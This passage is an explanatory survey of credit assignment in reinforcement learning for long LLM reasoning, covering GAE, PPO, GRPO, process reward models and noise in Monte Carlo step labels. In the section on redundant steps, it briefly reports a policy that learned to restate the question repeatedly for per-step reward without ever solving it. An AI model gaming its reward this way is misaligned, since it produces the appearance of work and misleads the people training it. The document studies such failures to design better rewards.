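# Noise in token-level and step-level credit for long chain-of-thought reasoning, and the case for outcome-based credit

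## How reinforcement learning assigns credit in a reasoning response

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that led to good results more likely. AI developers use it to teach large language models to reason. The model gets a problem, such as a mathematics competition question, and writes a chain of thought, often a very long one, before answering. A program then compares the answer with the known solution and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This score is called the outcome reward, and it is often the only feedback.

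The score applies to the whole response, reasoning and answer together, but training acts on tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the response. Every training method therefore has to determine, explicitly or by default, how much of the outcome to attribute to each token. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) traces the name to Marvin Minsky's work of 1961. Schulman and colleagues developed generalized advantage estimation while training simulated robots to walk, and many language-model developers now use it.

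### Writing as a sequence of choices

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) describes the standard setup, which treats generation as a decision process with one decision per token. The state is the prefix, which is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next token, and the policy is the model, viewed as a rule for choosing that token. Every token earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns the outcome reward.

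Appending a token to a prefix always gives the same new prefix, whereas a robot that tries to step forward may slip. All the randomness comes from how the policy samples tokens. A researcher can therefore return to any prefix, feed it to the model again, and sample a different continuation, which is very useful for assigning credit. Each such continuation, like each complete response, is called a rollout. The share of continuations that end in a correct answer is a Monte Carlo estimate of the probability of reaching a correct answer from that prefix. Few other environments allow this kind of rewinding. Zhang (2026) cautions in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, that feeding the text back in does not exactly restore the original computation, so rewinding can add some noise.

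*REAL* (2026) notes that, because the reward arrives only at the end, researchers commonly use a coarser description of the same process that treats the full response as a single action. Under this description, there is no credit to divide among tokens or steps.

### The policy gradient

The algorithms at issue here all adjust the model's parameters along the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the expected reward fastest. It has this form:

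gradient = average over sampled responses of Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to token aₜ after prefix sₜ, and ∇ log π is the change in parameters that would make that token more probable. The update multiplies this change by a weight A, so the token becomes more probable in that context if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. Disputes about credit are about what value A should have.

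Several choices of token weight give the same gradient on average. The crudest is the total reward. If correct responses score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the update strengthens every token of every correct response and ignores the wrong ones. This is very noisy because each token's weight depends on everything else in the response. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a number that may depend on the prefix but not on the token chosen next. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so subtracting the same number from all their weights changes the noise in the gradient but not its average.

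A natural baseline is the value of the prefix, V(s), which is the expected reward if the current policy continues from there. With a reward of 1 or 0, the value is the probability of reaching a correct answer. It depends on the policy as well as the text, so a stronger model would have a higher value at the same prefix. The advantage of a token is the expected reward after writing it minus the value before. Since appending a token is deterministic, this equals the probability of success from the prefix with the token minus the probability from the prefix without it. Schulman and colleagues point out that weighting tokens by their true advantage gives almost the lowest possible noise.

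### Estimating the advantage: what λ does

Nobody knows the true values, so training needs estimates. One source is a critic, a second network that predicts the value of every prefix. Given a critic, there are two obvious ways to work out a token's advantage. One takes the critic's prediction just after the token and subtracts its prediction just before. The other waits for the actual outcome and subtracts only the prediction before. Schulman and colleagues joined the two in a single formula, generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. It starts from the one-step change in predicted value,

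δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward for token t, and then adds up the later changes with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ reduces the weight of distant rewards when it is below 1. Language-model training normally sets γ to 1. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that this avoids penalizing long responses relative to short ones. The remaining setting is λ, which takes a value between 0 and 1.

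At λ=0, only the first term remains. No reward arrives before the end, so the estimate for each token before the last is V(next prefix) − V(prefix), which depends entirely on the critic's predictions. No reward can follow the last token, so the value after it is 0 by definition, and the outcome R takes its place, giving R − V(prefix). At λ=1, all the terms count fully. Every intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these predictions cancel and leave R − V(prefix).

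At λ=1 the critic serves only as a baseline, so even a terrible critic leaves the gradient right on average, but the estimate includes the randomness of everything that came after the token. At λ=0 most of that noise disappears, but every error the critic makes enters the credit. Schulman and colleagues considered this bias worse than the noise, because more samples average out noise, while a biased estimate can lead training to a poor result however much data it gets.

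Even with λ as close to 1 as 0.95, credit for most of a long response depends on the critic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's first widely known reasoning model, gives 0.95 as the default in most open-source code. At that setting, the weight shrinks by 5% with each token, to about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) after a hundred tokens and practically nothing after a thousand. In a response of 20,000 tokens, the actual outcome therefore directly affects credit only for the last stretch. When DeepSeek compared settings on MATH, a set of competition problems, the critic-based algorithm did considerably worse than the company's critic-free alternative at λ=0.95 and came close to it at λ=1.0. That comparison used one fairly small model on one task, but Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, also settled on λ=1 for models of up to 32 billion parameters, while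 noting that traditional reinforcement learning usually considers this setting suboptimal.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm with the critic, computes a separate advantage for every token by the GAE formula, then clips the update so that there is little to gain from changing a token's probability by a large amount at once. The critic learns alongside the policy. In the version that Kazemnejad and colleagues describe, its training minimises the squared difference between the predicted value at each prefix and the reward that followed. With only a final reward, that target is the same for every prefix in a response. A brilliant line and a blunder in the same correct solution both get the target 1, so the critic can learn to tell them apart only by comparing many responses. The critic also requires a lot of memory and compute, since it is typically about as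 large as the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues report poor accuracy for critics trained under these conditions.

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, does without a critic. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), arguing that a single reward at the last token makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token. For each problem the policy writes a group of responses, and the advantage of response i is

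Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

with the same number for every token in the response. In training its reasoning model DeepSeek used groups of 16. If eight of the sixteen are correct, the tokens of the correct ones all get +1 and the tokens of the others all get −1. If only one is correct, its tokens get nearly +4 and everyone else's a small negative number. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, the differences vanish and the group contributes nothing.

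Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, reports that a variant named Dr. GRPO drops this division, along with a term that adjusts for response length, and still trains well. Without the division, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. The group mean is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value before the model has written anything, so every token gets R − V(start), where PPO at λ=1 gives it R − V(prefix). The only difference is that PPO's baseline changes as the response unfolds.

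GRPO is still used at scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using it to train the specialist models whose skills DeepSeek then merged into its final system. PPO is also still in use. The replication survey cites one project, Logic-RL, in which PPO at λ=1 clearly beat GRPO, so the success of DeepSeek's models did not settle the choice between the two.

### A five-step example

In this example with invented numbers, the current policy solves a problem half the time, and one of its responses has five steps, where a step is a chunk of text such as a paragraph or a line. The first step restates the problem, which leaves the chance of success at 0.5. The second contains the key idea and raises the chance to 0.8. The third makes a false claim, which lowers it to 0.2. In the fourth, the model finds and corrects the claim, which restores the chance to 0.8. The fifth gives the right answer. The example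 assumes that the critic is perfect, the group mean is exactly 0.5, and each step counts as one action.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit at λ=0 | Credit at λ=1, perfect critic | Credit from plain group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2. Key idea | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3. False claim | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
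| 4. Finds and fixes it | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| 5. Right answer | 0.8 | 1.0 (the outcome) | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The λ=0 credits match how a reader would judge each step, and they sum to +0.5, the difference between the outcome reward and the probability of success at the start. The group baseline assigns the full +0.5 to every step. At λ=1, a step's credit is the sum of its own λ=0 credit and all later ones, so restating the problem gets +0.5 even though it contributed nothing.

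The false claim gets a credit of +0.2 at λ=1 and +0.5 under the group baseline, so in this response both methods make the same mistake slightly more likely, even with a perfect critic. Averaged over many responses, the claim's credit is negative, because most responses that contain it end up wrong. For λ between 0 and 1, the claim's credit in this response is −0.6 + 0.6λ + 0.2λ², which turns positive when λ rises above about 0.79.

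Good steps can also be penalised. If the model had never noticed its error and had given a wrong answer, the key idea in step 2 would have received −0.5 both at λ=1 and with the group baseline, but still +0.3 at λ=0. This favours λ=0 as long as the critic is perfect. If the critic missed the false claim and kept predicting 0.8, λ=0 would give both the mistake and its repair zero credit.

### Scores from reward models

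Scores for parts of a response can come from a process reward model (PRM) as well as from a critic. Researchers train a PRM to score each step, and its scores can serve as process rewards, which reach the policy before the outcome is known. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores only the finished response as a whole. Both kinds of model are also used outside training in best-of-N, which samples N responses to a problem and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

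*DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that uses a PRM. It normalises the step scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. Zhang argues that a PRM is best understood as itself a credit assignment mechanism, since it splits the final reward into one piece per step. This seems right for PRMs that estimate the chance of eventual success. It is less obvious for PRMs that judge whether a step is correct, and the two kinds of score can disagree.

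### One bit for tens of thousands of tokens

Real responses are much longer than five steps. During training, DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens and later raised the cap to 65,536. Zhang reports that the resulting model averaged about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Many newer models write more, though response lengths vary widely among them. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that, in failed attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 20,000 tokens on the hardest problems and 31,000 on the easiest, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 74,000 and 102,000. On the proof tasks of *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), with models at their highest reasoning effort, median response lengths ranged from 60,800 to 114,000 tokens across models.

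Each response receives only a binary reward. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that k responses to a problem therefore carry at most k bits of useful signal. A response carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. On a problem that the model solves once in sixteen attempts, a response carries about a third of a bit. A group of sixteen responses at 40,000 tokens each contains 640,000 tokens, but the rewards provide at most 16 bits of information about which responses were good.

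When Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the effect of single steps on a subset of MATH, most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise criticizes GRPO for spreading its update over every token when only a small fraction of positions carry useful signal. Both points support finer credit, but they also make errors in estimating it more important. If the true credit of most steps is close to zero, an estimate that is off by 0.1 will be mostly error at most steps, even if it catches an occasional serious mistake like the false claim above. A critic or PRM uses what it learned from other responses or other labels to predict where in the response the result was decided, without adding new facts about whether this particular answer was right. Finer credit helps only if those predictions are accurate enough, over tens of thousands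 of tokens, to train a better model than one score applied to everything.

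## What it means for a step to be good

We can't judge how accurate a step score is until we decide what it should measure. Researchers use "step reward" for at least four quantities: whether the step is correct, how likely the model is to succeed after it, how much the step changed that likelihood, and how much better the step did than a stated alternative. These quantities differ on dead ends, repetitions, mistakes and repairs, which are common in long reasoning. It is easy to use one in place of another because a sound step that moves the solution forward usually scores well on all four.

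### Four quantities

A step's correctness is 1 if the step is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and 0 otherwise. It depends only on the text. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that it should therefore stay the same no matter which policy continues from the step.

The value after a step, V^π(s′), is the chance that policy π succeeds when it continues from s′, the prefix that includes the step. This value depends on the policy, unlike the step's correctness.

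In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team distinguish PRMs from value models. In their usage, a PRM evaluates whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will succeed. They argue that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo estimates have trouble locating errors because this training confuses the two.

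The change in value, V^π(s′) − V^π(s), is the advantage from the previous section, applied to a whole step. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which value and its change rank steps differently. A search holds two partial solutions, with values 0.60 and 0.30, and can keep two of their continuations. The best two continuations of the first have values 0.70 and 0.55, and the best continuation of the second has value 0.50. Ranking by value keeps 0.70 and 0.55, although the step to 0.55 lowered the value by 0.05 and the discarded step to 0.50 raised it by 0.20. The rankings differ because the value of a prefix also includes everything that went well or badly before the latest step.

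The last quantity measures a step against a stated alternative. Zhang's survey of credit assignment defines it by an experiment that returns to the state before the step, takes the actual step a in one branch and a reference step a′ in the other, continues both under the same conditions, and compares the average rewards.

Δ = E[R | s, a, ρ] − E[R | s, a′, ρ], with a′ drawn from q

Here q is the chosen distribution of reference steps, and ρ specifies the policy that writes the continuation, its maximum length, the grader, and the treatment of randomness. Changing any of these changes the quantity. If q is the policy's own distribution over next steps and the same policy writes the continuation, Δ equals the change in value, because the value before a step is the average of the values after all the steps the policy might take.

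A step's credit depends on the reference it is compared with. Suppose the policy picks step A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the values after these steps are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. The value before the step is their probability-weighted average, 0.7, so A has an advantage of +0.1. Compared with B, A's credit is 0, and compared with C, it is +0.5. Saying that a step "contributed" 0.5 is therefore incomplete without stating the reference.

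### Five hard cases

The table below gives the four quantities for some awkward steps. The values for the current policy are invented. The first row is the false claim from the five-step example.

| Step | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Change in value | Contrast with a stated alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, later corrected | No | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 against the true claim (0.9) |
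| Valid step into a dead end | Yes | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 against a method the model can finish (0.7) |
| Repeats an established result | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 against moving straight on (0.9) |
| Flawed step that yields the right answer | No | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 0 against a valid calculation (1.0) |
| Wrong path taken to explore | No | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 against a blind guess (0.1), −0.5 against the direct solution (0.9) |

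How far a false claim lowers the value of a step depends on how often the policy later corrects it. If the policy almost always does, the value might fall only from 0.9 to 0.85. Xie and colleagues call such a step a false positive, because it is incorrect but earns a high score through later self-correction. They have a language model read each sampled continuation and count the continuation as a failure if it explicitly corrects the step. This changes the target from the chance of success to the chance of success without retracting the step, which would be close to zero for the false claim above.

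The repair is harder to label, because "correct" can refer to the step or to everything so far. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that the human annotators of PRM800K, a widely used set of step labels, stopped at the first error, so a later repair has no label. The Qwen team likewise dropped every step after the first one labelled incorrect. In the basic formulation in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), all later steps inherit an error, so the repair is incorrect too. An extension in the same paper represents reasoning as a graph of claims and inferences, from which the model can delete a faulty claim along with its error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a step incorrect if it builds on an error, and correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach.

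Gan and colleagues track whether the prefix still contains an unresolved error. Their model predicts for each step a break probability α, that it spoils a valid prefix, and a repair probability β, that it restores an invalid one. The probability g that the prefix is valid then follows

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ

starting from 1. If the false claim has α = 0.9, g drops to 0.1. If the correction has β = 0.9 and no chance of breaking anything, g climbs back to 0.91. This handles the repair sensibly, but validity is still not value: a prefix can be free of errors and hopeless.

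A step can be correct and still lead to a dead end. For example, a model might correctly expand a product into twenty terms that it then cannot simplify. A perfect checker of correctness would give this step the highest score, but a perfect value estimate would give it a score near zero. Xie and colleagues count the low score as a false negative, which it is if the aim is to verify a proof. But the low score is useful for training this model, because the model does better when it avoids the expansion. A stronger model might finish the calculation easily and have no reason to avoid it.

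A redundant step, such as restating a result, is correct and keeps a high value high. If a training method rewards correctness or value at every step, ten restatements are rewarded ten times. Setlur and colleagues observed this problem when they rewarded steps with values measured under a strong second model. The policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. Rewarding the change in value avoids this problem because the change is zero for each restatement.

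A flawed step can still lead to the right answer. Asked to simplify 16/64, a model can strike out both sixes and write 1/4. Because the answer is right, the value after the step is 1.0, the change in value is positive, and the outcome reward is 1. Of the quantities in the table, only correctness reveals the flaw. Estimating credit more precisely cannot fix this as long as all the credit comes from whether the final answer matches.

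*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. To deal with the problem, the team excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from training, along with any question whose answer the model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning.

**An exploratory wrong path.** Trying an approach that turns out to be wrong is better than guessing blindly and worse than solving the problem directly, so even the sign of its contrast depends on the reference. None of the four quantities includes the benefit of practising recovery, because they all describe how good a step is for a fixed policy, and that benefit would appear in the policy after training.

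### Kimi k1.5's argument against value functions

The Kimi Team trained without a critic, partly for efficiency and partly because of a hypothesis about wrong paths. Its argument runs as follows:

1. A partial chain of thought can continue with step z, which leads directly to the right answer, or with step z′, which contains errors.
2. A perfect value function would give z a higher value than z′.
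3. Standard credit assignment would therefore give z′ a negative advantage and make it less likely.
4. Yet exploring z′ is extremely valuable, because a model that goes wrong and then recovers can learn trial and error, which long reasoning needs.
5. A reward based on the final answer lets the model learn this pattern from z′, as long as it recovers and gets the answer right.

The Kimi Team concludes that value functions may be poorly suited to long reasoning. Its argument assumes an oracle, so more accurate critics would not answer it. *DeepSeek-R1* raises a different objection, which better critics could answer. A model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial response.

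The inference from 2 to 3 does not always hold. For z′ to have a negative advantage, it must be worse than the policy's average next step, not just worse than z. Suppose that on a hard problem the policy finds z only 5% of the time, tries z′ 25% of the time with a 0.3 chance of recovering and succeeding, and otherwise takes a step with a 0.1 chance of success. The value before the step is then about 0.2, so z′ has an advantage of about +0.1. Training with a perfect value function would reinforce the flawed path, because it is one of the model's better options on this problem.

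When z′ is worse than average, the step that corrects it still gets credit. In the five-step example, the perfect critic at λ=0 assigns −0.6 to the false claim and +0.6 to the correction, the largest credit of any step. The update on the correction makes the model more likely to look for and fix the error in contexts that already contain it. Because the policy's choices depend on the prefix, the model can learn this recovery without learning to choose z′.

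Outcome rewards also discourage z′ on average. With the values in the table and a group mean of 0.5, one in five responses containing the false claim recovers and gives the claim a credit of +0.5. The other four give it −0.5, so its average credit is −0.3, while the true claim's is +0.4. A perfect value function gives the two claims −0.6 and +0.1. The gap is 0.7 with both methods, and only the gap affects the average gradient, so both push the policy away from the false claim equally hard. The Kimi Team's point 5 covers only the responses that recover. The team's algorithm subtracts the mean reward of the sampled responses, much as the plain group baseline does, so this calculation should apply to it at least roughly.

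The team's length reward discourages detours more directly. Among responses to the same problem, a correct one receives a bonus that ranges from +0.5 if it is the shortest to −0.5 if it is the longest, multiplied by a weighting parameter. A correct response with a long detour therefore receives a lower reward than a direct one. The team turned this reward on only after an initial phase because it could slow early training, so it did not penalize detours at first.

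The objection is much stronger against scores that penalise errors in isolation. A PRM trained only on labels up to the first error learns that a false claim is bad but has no examples from which to learn that correcting it is good. Training a model on these scores could discourage risky attempts without rewarding the corrections that follow. A subtler worry remains even when the values are accurate. A model that makes fewer mistakes gets less practice at fixing them, and no measure of success under the current policy includes the benefit of that practice.

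In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt that this practice matters much. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and treated everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2%. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

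Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models on responses cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on six candidates beat training on one by about 4 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

These results suggest that models gain little from correcting finished answers. They are less relevant to the Kimi Team's z′, because the model could make that error and correct it before proposing any answer, as in the five-step example. The fine-tuning data also consisted of correct solutions, even when cut at the first candidate answer, so it must have contained few corrections of wrong answers for the models to imitate.

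### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur and colleagues share the Kimi Team's starting point. They argue that a policy may need simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer, and that process rewards should therefore not measure correctness. But they keep the change in value and measure it under a different policy μ, which they call the prover. A step makes progress if it raises the prover's chance of finishing the problem. In training, each step then has an effective reward of

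V^π(s′) + α[V^μ(s′) − V^μ(s)]

where the first term is the value after the step under the policy in training and α sets the weight of progress.

Using the policy as its own prover makes the average update larger but leaves it pointing in the same direction as with outcome rewards alone. This is because subtracting V^π(s) from the first term doesn't change the average gradient, and the whole expression then equals (1 + α) times the ordinary advantage. So even perfect knowledge of a policy's own value changes can only reduce the noise in training. A different direction has to come from another source, and Setlur and colleagues get it from a separate prover.

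Their example is the pair of equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One step correctly proposes to eliminate y, and another wrongly claims that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25. The base policy struggles after either step. A very capable prover solves the problem after either one, noticing the false equation if necessary, so it registers no progress from either step. A less capable prover succeeds only after the correct step, so it can be used to distinguish the two.

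A useful prover must therefore distinguish the base policy's steps without ranking them too differently from the base policy. One family of candidates is the base policy with best-of-K sampling. If the base policy succeeds with probability p and selection is perfect, best-of-K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A step that raises p from 0.05 to 0.20 raises the base policy's value by 0.15. With K = 4, it raises the prover's value by about 0.40. With K = 64, the increase is only about 0.04, because the prover almost always succeeds even without the step.

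Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict this kind of progress and used the predictions as step rewards for Gemma 2 models, which predate long reasoning models. With these rewards, reinforcement learning needed about a sixth as many samples as with outcome rewards alone. That is a large gain, but it is evidence for only one carefully chosen quantity. Progress depends on the prover, so the same step can earn a lot of credit under one prover and none under another, and even a perfect estimate would be useless if the prover were badly chosen.

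### Which data can determine credit

The available data may not determine Δ. Zhang's survey proves that they do when a researcher can restore the state before the step, run both the actual and the reference step from there, and keep everything downstream the same. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of Δ. Using records of past responses instead requires the stronger assumptions that nothing outside the recorded state influenced both the choice of step and the result, and that both steps could have occurred in that state.

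Without such assumptions, even the sign of the credit can be undetermined. Zhang shows this with a hidden coin flip Z that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The recorded text is always the same, the action always equals Z, and the reward is always 1. The records therefore show both actions succeeding every time. Two different worlds could have produced them:

| World | Action 1 succeeds | Action 0 succeeds | Average effect of action 1 over action 0 |
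|---|---|---|---|
| First | Always | Only if Z = 0 | +1/2 |
| Second | Only if Z = 1 | Always | −1/2 |

The recorded action works in both worlds, so the failures never appear in the records. More records of the same kind would not help, and neither would a better model trained on them.

This result matters most for agents that use tools or websites, where the transcript can omit part of the environment's state. In text-only reasoning, the prefix contains nearly everything that affects what comes next, and researchers can rewind to it. They generally need to, because a prefix thousands of tokens long will rarely occur twice in a set of recorded responses. Zhang treats scores from critics, PRMs and language-model judges as predictions or proxies until someone calibrates them against actual continuations.

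Rewinding by text does not quite restore what the proof requires. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) compared it with restoring the saved internal state on grade-school mathematics problems. Matteson sampled continuations after the chosen token and after the runner-up wherever the model's top two choices were close in probability, and took the difference in success rates as the credit. Repeating the same batch of requests from the saved state changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 9% to 23% of the eligible cases, while feeding the text back in changed it in 34% to 49%. The cause was rounding, which varies with how the software groups its computations and can change which token is chosen later.

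Most of the changes were to or from zero, and outright reversals were rare. The errors roughly cancelled on average, so methods that pool many tokens should be affected little. Methods that pick out "critical" tokens are more affected, because the set of tokens with credit of at least 0.5 in either direction differed noticeably between the two procedures. Software that makes the rounding independent of grouping removed the disagreement completely, but it does not remove sampling error. With four continuations per token and success rates near one half, the standard error of the estimated credit is about 0.35, which is larger than the true effect of most steps.

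## Errors in the labels given to single steps

A PRM learns to score steps from a large set of labeled steps. The labels come from human annotators, Monte Carlo continuations, or a language model that judges the solution, and all three sources produce errors. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but the PRM learns to repeat systematic ones.

### Human annotators

A human annotator can check a step directly, without waiting to see where it leads, so researchers usually treat human labels as the standard for judging the other two sources. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes how OpenAI collected PRM800K. Every labeler had to answer 30 quality-control questions before the main phase. OpenAI inserted more at random during the work so that it could remove labelers whose quality fell too far. The labelers produced 1,085,590 labels. OpenAI dropped the quality-control labels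 and those from tasks that a labeler could not complete, which left about 800,000.

Each step takes more work to label when the mathematics is harder. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark built from model-written solutions to very difficult open-ended problems. Most of its annotators had advanced graduate training in mathematics. They had official solutions to compare against, and three rounds of review followed the first annotation. The process took more than 500 hours.

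Even experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators with doctoral-level expertise to find the first wrong step in solutions written by language models. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions for which no three annotators agreed. Among the solutions it kept, the first three annotators agreed on 96% of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 48% of the flawed solutions to the hardest competition problems.

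The team also discarded solutions in which the annotators found no error although the final answer was wrong. These made up fewer than 1% of solutions and were mostly for Olympiad-level problems. Annotators may also have missed errors in solutions with the right answer, which this check would not catch, so the true rate of missed errors is probably higher. Human labels are therefore a good standard for easy problems but a less reliable one for hard problems, where the other two sources also do worst.

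### Monte Carlo labels and their arithmetic

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced annotators with sampling. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, a model called the completer writes N continuations from the prefix that ends with that step. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. With N = 8, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 270,000 to MATH.

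When Wang and colleagues used a PRM trained on hard labels to choose among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, it beat an ORM by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on which model wrote the solutions. The labels were therefore useful, but a PRM can help to pick a good solution even when many of its training labels are wrong, and simple arithmetic suggests that many of them will be.

If the completer succeeds from a prefix with probability p, the chance that the hard label is 1 is

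1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| True success rate | Labelled correct, N = 4 | Labelled correct, N = 8 | Labelled correct, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a step has a success rate of 10% and a researcher labels it twice, using eight continuations each time, the two labels will disagree 49% of the time, nearly as often as two coin flips would.

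The errors add up over a solution because labelling usually stops at the first step from which no continuation succeeds. If a solution has ten correct steps and the completer has a 30% chance of success from every prefix, each step has a 94% chance of being labelled "correct", but all ten get that label only 55% of the time. The other 45% of such solutions are wrongly labelled as containing an error. If the success rate is 10% throughout, fewer than one solution in 200 gets ten correct labels.

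Soft labels avoid the cutoff but not the sampling error. The standard error of a success rate p estimated from N continuations is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 0.18 when p is 0.5 and N is 8. Credit for a step requires the difference between two such estimates, one before the step and one after, and this difference has a standard error of 0.25. A step that changes nothing will therefore appear to raise or lower the success rate by at least 0.25 about 45% of the time.

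Detecting a small change in value takes a very large number of continuations. Suppose a step raises the value from 0.50 to 0.55. With N continuations from each of the prefixes before and after the step, the standard error of the measured change is about √(0.5/N). For a change of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, N must be about 800. Even then, the measured change would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. A response with 100 steps would need roughly 80,000 continuations, and if these averaged 10,000 tokens each, labelling the response would take about 800 million tokens.

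The labels are better for training than these figures suggest. A PRM trains on millions of steps, and the random errors in soft labels cancel across many similar steps. This is also why VinePPO can use Monte Carlo values inside PPO with few continuations per prefix. The errors in hard labels do not cancel in the same way, because the average hard label for steps with a 10% success rate is 0.57 however many such steps the PRM trains on.

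### Errors that more sampling cannot remove

With unlimited continuations, a soft label would equal the value of the prefix under the completer, which is not a measure of whether the step is correct. Hard labels have a worse problem, because more sampling makes them less accurate on any error from which the completer sometimes recovers. Each added continuation makes the label "correct" more likely, and with unlimited continuations it would be certain. In the five-step example, the value after the false claim was 0.2, so the claim would be labeled "correct" 83% of the time with eight continuations and 97% of the time with sixteen.

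Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared their labels with the hard labels. The accuracy of the hard labels peaked at 86% with four continuations and declined as the researchers added more, which they attributed to false positives. Meanwhile, the soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, found the same kind of error in a sample of 1,000 steps from PRM800K, where some steps that humans had marked wrong still had successful continuations.

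The opposite error is labeling a valid step "incorrect" because the completer usually fails to reach the right answer from it. With eight continuations, the correct step into a dead end, which has a value of 0.1, would get this label 43% of the time. More sampling fixes the hard label here, but the soft label stays near 0.1.

Monte Carlo labels depend heavily on the completer and partly measure how familiar it is with the problem. Wang and colleagues got better labels from larger completers, and much worse ones from a completer that had not been trained on the questions being labeled.

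A solution can also reach the right answer despite flawed steps. Zheng and colleagues found at least one flawed step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, and, among Olympiad-level problems, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The solutions came from twelve open models that are now well behind the frontier, so current rates may be lower, but the rate rose with difficulty for all twelve. On hard problems, the completer may therefore reach the right answer through further errors, so its success is poor evidence about the step being examined.

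How often the labels are wrong depends on the task and on what counts as wrong. The GSM8K test above found errors in 14% of step labels at best. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), human inspectors corrected 46 of 450 Monte Carlo labels (about 10%) on reasoning about how to test code. The inspectors started from the existing labels, which may have made them more inclined to agree. On the PRM800K test set, Xie and colleagues found error rates of 34% to 39% for hard labels, depending on the completer.

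### ProcessBench and language models as judges

The 3,400 solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected form ProcessBench, now a standard test for PRMs. For each solution, a model must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. On a flawed solution, it succeeds only if it names that exact step. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on error-free ones. Researchers usually compute F1 for each of the four problem sets and average the results.

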